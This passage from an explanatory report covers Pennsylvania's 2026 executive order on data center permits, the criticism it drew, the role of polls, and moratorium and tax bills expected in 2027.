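The permit rules do not apply to data centers of 25 megawatts or less, so most traditional ones are exempt. The order does not define a "project", so it is unclear whether a developer could stay under the limit by dividing a campus into separate projects.

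The order also exempts permit applications that the DEP received before 18 August. This includes existing applications for the 20 facilities, but not new applications for the same sites. According to Robinson's presentation in *Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts*, four or five projects already had permits for their first phase. Shapiro or a later governor can change or cancel the order at any time.

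### Criticism and the influence of polls

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, said it shared Shapiro's goals but objected to rules "changed midstream" for companies that had already made plans. Analysts told Good (2026) that the order could push projects out of the state and weaken investors' confidence in power producers. The timing objection is strongest for projects that have local support but still need new permits, and weaker for speculative proposals, in which developers have invested little.

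Other critics thought the order did too little. Garrity wanted a moratorium, which neighboring New York had already adopted. Democratic state senator Katie Muth had proposed one that would also have blocked projects already under review, which Shapiro's order does not affect. Clean energy groups were more favorable. Vote Solar's *PA Executive Order Signals Progress on Data Center Accountability* (2026) welcomed the new requirements but also supported legislation, which a future governor could not cancel with another order.

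Shapiro said that hearing from residents had shaped his view, but there is no direct evidence that polls did. He announced the GRID standards three weeks before Quinnipiac released its February result, so he could not have been responding to that result. The August order came five weeks after Quinnipiac's July poll, which was less favorable to data centers and to his handling of them. The timing is consistent with a response to the polls, but also to local protests, the Senate's inaction or Garrity's campaign. The reasons listed in the order include energy costs, pollution and speculative projects, but not public opinion.

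### Bills expected in 2027

Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November 2026, so lawmakers have to reintroduce any bill that did not pass. Democrats are taking control of both chambers, so the House's bills on electricity costs and disclosure have a better chance than they had under the Republican Senate. Houston Harbaugh describes three 2026 proposals to pause development, any of which lawmakers could reintroduce.

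| Bill in 2026 | Who could impose the pause | Maximum length | Which data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Bill 2496 | A municipality, by resolution | 180 days | New applications |
| Senate Bill 1345 and House Bill 2533 | A municipality, by ordinance after a hearing | 18 months | 25 megawatts or more |
| Senate Bill 1359 | The state, automatically | 36 months | "Hyperscale", which could mean as little as 1 megawatt in some areas |

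The two local options would give municipalities a power that the *Naylor* decision denied them. Houston Harbaugh argues that municipalities do not need this power because the Planning Code already gives them 180 days to correct their zoning. But to use that procedure, a municipality has to declare its own ordinance invalid, which led to a lawsuit in Olyphant. House Bill 2496 would not require such a declaration.

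The 18-month bill would require local officials to study effects on water, the power grid and public safety, and would leave existing approvals in place. One of its supporters, Jarrett Coleman, will no longer be in the Senate in 2027.

Muth's Senate Bill 1359 would do the most to turn statewide opposition into a halt on construction, because it would stop projects even where local officials want them. It would also cover power plants and transmission lines built for data centers. Houston Harbaugh, a firm whose clients would lose business under a moratorium, reasonably objects that the bill would block a project on an empty industrial site along with one that might strain a rural water supply. A new Democratic majority does not guarantee that the bill will become law, since Shapiro chose not to impose a moratorium in August and could veto one.

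Another pair of bills, Senate Bill 1344 and House Bill 2532, would have repealed the sales tax exemption for data center equipment and used the revenue to reduce the gas tax. Repeal would make Pennsylvania less attractive to developers without changing any municipality's zoning powers. It would also remove one of the main incentives to meet the GRID standards.

Federal policy could limit what the state does, although zoning is mainly a matter of state law. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws called for Congress to override many of them, but it exempted laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Federal regulators have more direct control over the power grid, and several of Shapiro's proposals on who pays for new power supplies depend on PJM rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve.
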